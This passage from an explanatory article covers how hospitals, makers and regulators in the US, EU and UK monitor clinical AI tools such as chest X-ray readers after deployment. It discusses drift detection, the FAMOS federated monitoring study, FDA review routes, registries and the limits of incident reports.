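The detector picked up a 40% increase in men when it had 4,000 images, but never when it had 500. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. A hospital that ran such a test every month at the usual 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed.

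Checking inputs can also show when a hospital's performance checks no longer reflect its patients. Suppose a tool is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital re-reads the scans of 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients. It finds an error rate of 11%. If the patient mix reverses but the hospital keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women, it will still find 11%, while the true rate has risen to 19%.

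### A shared monitoring service in two NHS trusts

A hospital that can't build such a system could use a shared one. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated a shared system at two NHS trusts with two commercial chest X-ray tools. It was "federated" because the images stayed in each hospital and only summaries went to a central dashboard. The platform processed 898 stored X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

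At the first trust, the platform marked 78 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had a real problem, such as poor positioning or a visible implant. But about a tenth of images exceed the cut-off for "unusual", so the platform was bound to mark roughly that many.

CUSUM charts tracked how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. They gave four alarms, three for one tool and one for the other. The team set each chart to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for running many charts. Two tools with 20 findings each, checked for both rises and falls, would need 80 charts, which would produce about four alarms by chance alone.

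The platform also tracked how often readers accepted the tool's results. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the tool stayed steady at the first trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the task. At the second, senior trainees did the reviews around their normal duties, and agreement rose from about 71% to 83% on the fitted trend. The rise could reflect growing automation bias or justified confidence in the tool, and the study had no confirmed diagnoses to distinguish the two.

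Any monitoring that uses the doctor's report as the truth has a weakness. As doctors come to rely on a tool, they agree with it more often, and the tool appears to improve.

The study shows that such a service can run inside hospitals. Neither maker updated its tool during the study and nobody deliberately introduced a fault, so the study cannot show whether the platform would detect one. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. The results on inputs and outputs cover only the first trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the second trust's data.

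### How a device reaches the US market and changes afterwards

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category, with "special controls" that every later device in the category must meet.

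The FDA can publish a device's classification long after it takes effect. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that on November 30 the FDA published orders classifying software that analyses images from a swallowed camera and software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys tissue. Both classifications had applied since December 2023. The controls for the camera software cover risks such as false positives and failure of the algorithm.

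Artera's prostate device went through De Novo, and the company then used it as the comparison for a breast cancer device, which the FDA cleared under 510(k). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows how loose "equivalent" can be, since the new device examines a different organ and also uses the patient's age, the size of the tumour and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes.

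According to the summary, the FDA relied on both the comparison and a new study of 1,271 patients, 81% of them from one site. Among patients rated "high" risk, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 20.1% for white patients and 6.4% for African American patients. The 6.4% figure is based on four metastases among 63 people, so it may be far off.

A maker normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and which the FDA approves in advance. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance on these plans to December 2024, and Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that the FDA reissued it in August 2025.

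The plan for Artera's breast device lets the company add new slide scanners and file formats after repeating the tests it did for one of the original scanners. It does not let Artera retrain the model, which is locked. In a reproducibility study, three laboratories scanned 50 samples on both original scanners. One scanner led to a "high" result for 25 samples and the other for 24. This kind of test takes days and can be done without data on patient outcomes. A similar test before each update to a mammography machine might have prevented the trouble in Scotland.

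A plan that covered retraining could speed up repairs, such as adding images from a group for which the tool works poorly. It would also make the tests agreed in advance more important. A retrained model could pass a test of average accuracy and still do worse for some patients, as the Transpara update did.

The FDA has not finalised its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which it published in draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending September 2027, up from the FDA's second-tier list.

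The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. It suggests judging these devices somewhat as medical schools judge doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinics. It also suggests monitoring them after sale in proportion to their risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice.

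### Tools outside FDA review

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
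- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans or tissue slides remains a medical device, but software that reads records may be exempt, depending on its inputs. Routine blood pressure readings from separate visits generally don't count as a pattern, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings do.

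The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. Experiments on automation bias show that doctors often follow wrong advice even when they have everything they need to reject it. An exempt tool can therefore meet the condition even if doctors rely on it heavily, and no regulator will have checked its accuracy.

The 2026 version relaxed the FDA's earlier position. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner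 at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Another gap in oversight is laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In 2024 the FDA adopted a rule to bring them gradually under device regulation. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Federal laboratory rules still apply, but they mainly cover whether the laboratory runs a test reliably, not whether the result helps patients. Artera's hormone therapy result comes from its laboratory test, so the FDA has scrutinized it less than the company's risk estimate, even though the hormone therapy result bears more directly on treatment.

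Hospitals have duties of their own under anti-discrimination law. Under a 2024 federal rule implementing section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, those that receive federal money had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for such inputs would miss the tool that predicted cost instead of illness, which did not use race, and a chest X-ray model that receives only the image. The general ban on discrimination still covers these tools, but a hospital would have to compare error rates between groups to detect bias in them.

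### Europe's delayed duties

In the EU, an independent "notified body" must assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, and makers must keep collecting data on their devices afterwards. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need such an assessment. These duties cover areas such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows the date for medical devices moving from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The stated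 aim of the delay is to have the necessary standards ready first.

Some of the postponed duties fall on hospitals. The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the maker's instructions and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A 30-day limit, like the one that caused the FAMOS study to lose its data, would be too short.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier to compare error rates between groups.

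Device law may change as well. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for AI devices. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that the proposal would also end fixed recertification every five years. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee would keep most of the proposal. Ending fixed recertification would remove a scheduled outside check, although every five years is already too infrequent for software whose results can change overnight.

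### The UK's programme

The UK's regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require makers to monitor their devices more actively after sale and report serious incidents faster. In its AI Airlock programme, which began in 2024, the MHRA works with makers to test how existing rules apply to difficult products. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

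### What hospitals do

Before a hospital starts using a tool, it can test it on its own past cases. The 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, recommends this because a product may not perform as well locally as in its published results. It suggests judging the tool by its positive and negative predictive values at the hospital's disease rate, and sorting its errors into types so that radiologists know which errors to expect. A hospital that can't do this should at least compare its scanners and patients with those in the maker's tests.

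The statement also covers how likely staff are to notice each kind of error and to correct it, and what happens to the patient if they don't. A missed tumour in a scan that the tool has moved to the back of the queue is harder to notice than a misplaced outline around a kidney, so it deserves closer monitoring even if it is rarer.

When a disease is rare, many of a tool's alerts are false alarms. A hospital can sometimes avoid these by using the tool only on patients who are more likely to have the disease. For example, collapsed lungs are more common among inpatients than outpatients, so a tool that detects them will have a higher positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct) if the hospital runs it only on inpatients' X-rays. However, outpatients then get no help from it.

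The societies want hospitals to reassess a tool's performance at least once a year, and whenever the tool is updated or relevant equipment changes. Hospitals should decide beforehand whom to tell when something goes wrong and how to work while the tool is off. They should also count the scans the tool fails to process, since its accuracy doesn't help those patients.

Practice falls well short of this. The statement cites a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's diagnostic accuracy. Some large institutions do much more. Luis and colleagues describe daily, weekly and annual checks at the Mayo Clinic and a programme at Stanford that also tracks a tool's effect on care. Both institutions have far more technical staff than an ordinary hospital.

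### Registries and small hospitals

Suppose a small hospital sees 60 cancers a year, and its tool normally misses 6 of them. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will miss 12 a year. The expected number of misses per month rises only from 0.5 to 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a single month. The hospital might need a year to be reasonably sure the tool had become less accurate, even if it learned of every missed cancer immediately.

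Ten such hospitals with the same tool would together see 60 cancers in about five weeks. This is why registries, which collect results from many sites, are useful. The radiology societies also see them as a way to locate faults. For example, a registry might show that a tool for detecting brain bleeds began doing badly on one CT scanner after that scanner was updated.

Pooling helps most when the fault is in the tool itself. If sensitivity fell to 80% at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure would only fall from 90% to 89%. To catch a local fault like this, a registry has to report results by site and scanner, but the numbers for each are small again. Local faults are easier to find by tracking outputs, as in the CUSUM example, because every scan produces an output but only a few patients have cancer.

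### What incident reports and recalls miss

Regulators learn about many device failures from incident reports. These can lead to a recall, in which the maker corrects the product or removes it from use. Reports work well when a failure is obvious, such as when software crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient. The MHRA's software guidance lists missed signs of an acute stroke on a brain scan as an example of what makers should report.

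A gradual decline produces no such event. In the 1,000-patient example, the tool misses 10 ill patients when it works as intended. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses 20, and nothing distinguishes the extra 10 from the others. A doctor who discovers one of them will probably take it for an ordinary error by an imperfect tool, or blame the radiologist who signed the report.

Unequal performance is even harder to detect from incident reports, because it shows up only when someone compares error rates between patient groups. The reports also rarely include the number of patients the tool assessed, so ten reports could mean that a tool is dangerous or just that it is widely used. In the US, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary.

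A short list of recalls is therefore weak evidence that AI tools are safe, and a long one may partly reflect makers who look hard for faults. Luis and colleagues call reliance on incident reports, occasional audits and informal feedback reactive and inconsistent. Their criticism is sound, although their own product is an alternative to these methods.

### Who should carry the burden?

There is a strong argument that makers should monitor their own tools. They know how the model works, decide when to update it, and are the only ones who can repair it. They also earn money from each sale, and one maker can spread the cost of monitoring over hundreds of hospitals. But makers have a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results in their tools' favor. They also usually cannot see biopsy results or learn that a hospital has changed its scanner settings unless the hospital helps.

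Hospitals have that information and are responsible for the patients, but monitoring is expensive. The radiology societies say the licence fee is typically a small part of what a tool costs to run, and that building continuous monitoring in-house is probably beyond most institutions. If the law assigned the job to hospitals, large centres would comply, while small ones would either give up useful tools or claim to monitor them without really doing so. Either outcome would hurt patients at small hospitals, which often have the fewest specialists to catch a tool's mistakes.

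RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for a separate legal framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These centres can test a model on the patients it will be used for. The case for a separate framework is much weaker once another hospital adopts the model, because that hospital's scanners and patients may differ.

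Regulators can require makers and hospitals to share data with each other, which neither can force the other to do. But regulators cannot monitor every scanner, and a fixed rule such as a yearly test would be too slow for some tools and wasteful for others.

The most workable way to divide the checks is to give each party those it can do cheaply. The maker would supply the expected range of outputs, announce every update and pay for testing it. The hospital would record changes to its equipment and pass on confirmed diagnoses. An independent registry or monitoring service would analyse the data, so a small hospital would not need its own statistician.

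Until such services exist, a small hospital can still track the weekly share of patients flagged on each scanner, which takes little more than a spreadsheet. It can also rerun a fixed set of old scans after each update to the tool. The hospital needs both checks. Rerunning the old scans would reveal a change in the tool but not in the scanner, because they were taken before the scanner changed.

Registries are the hardest part to start, because each hospital bears the cost of sending data while the benefits go to all of them. In 2024 the radiology societies knew of no specific rule requiring makers to track an AI tool's performance over time, and thought demand for registries might stay limited without one.
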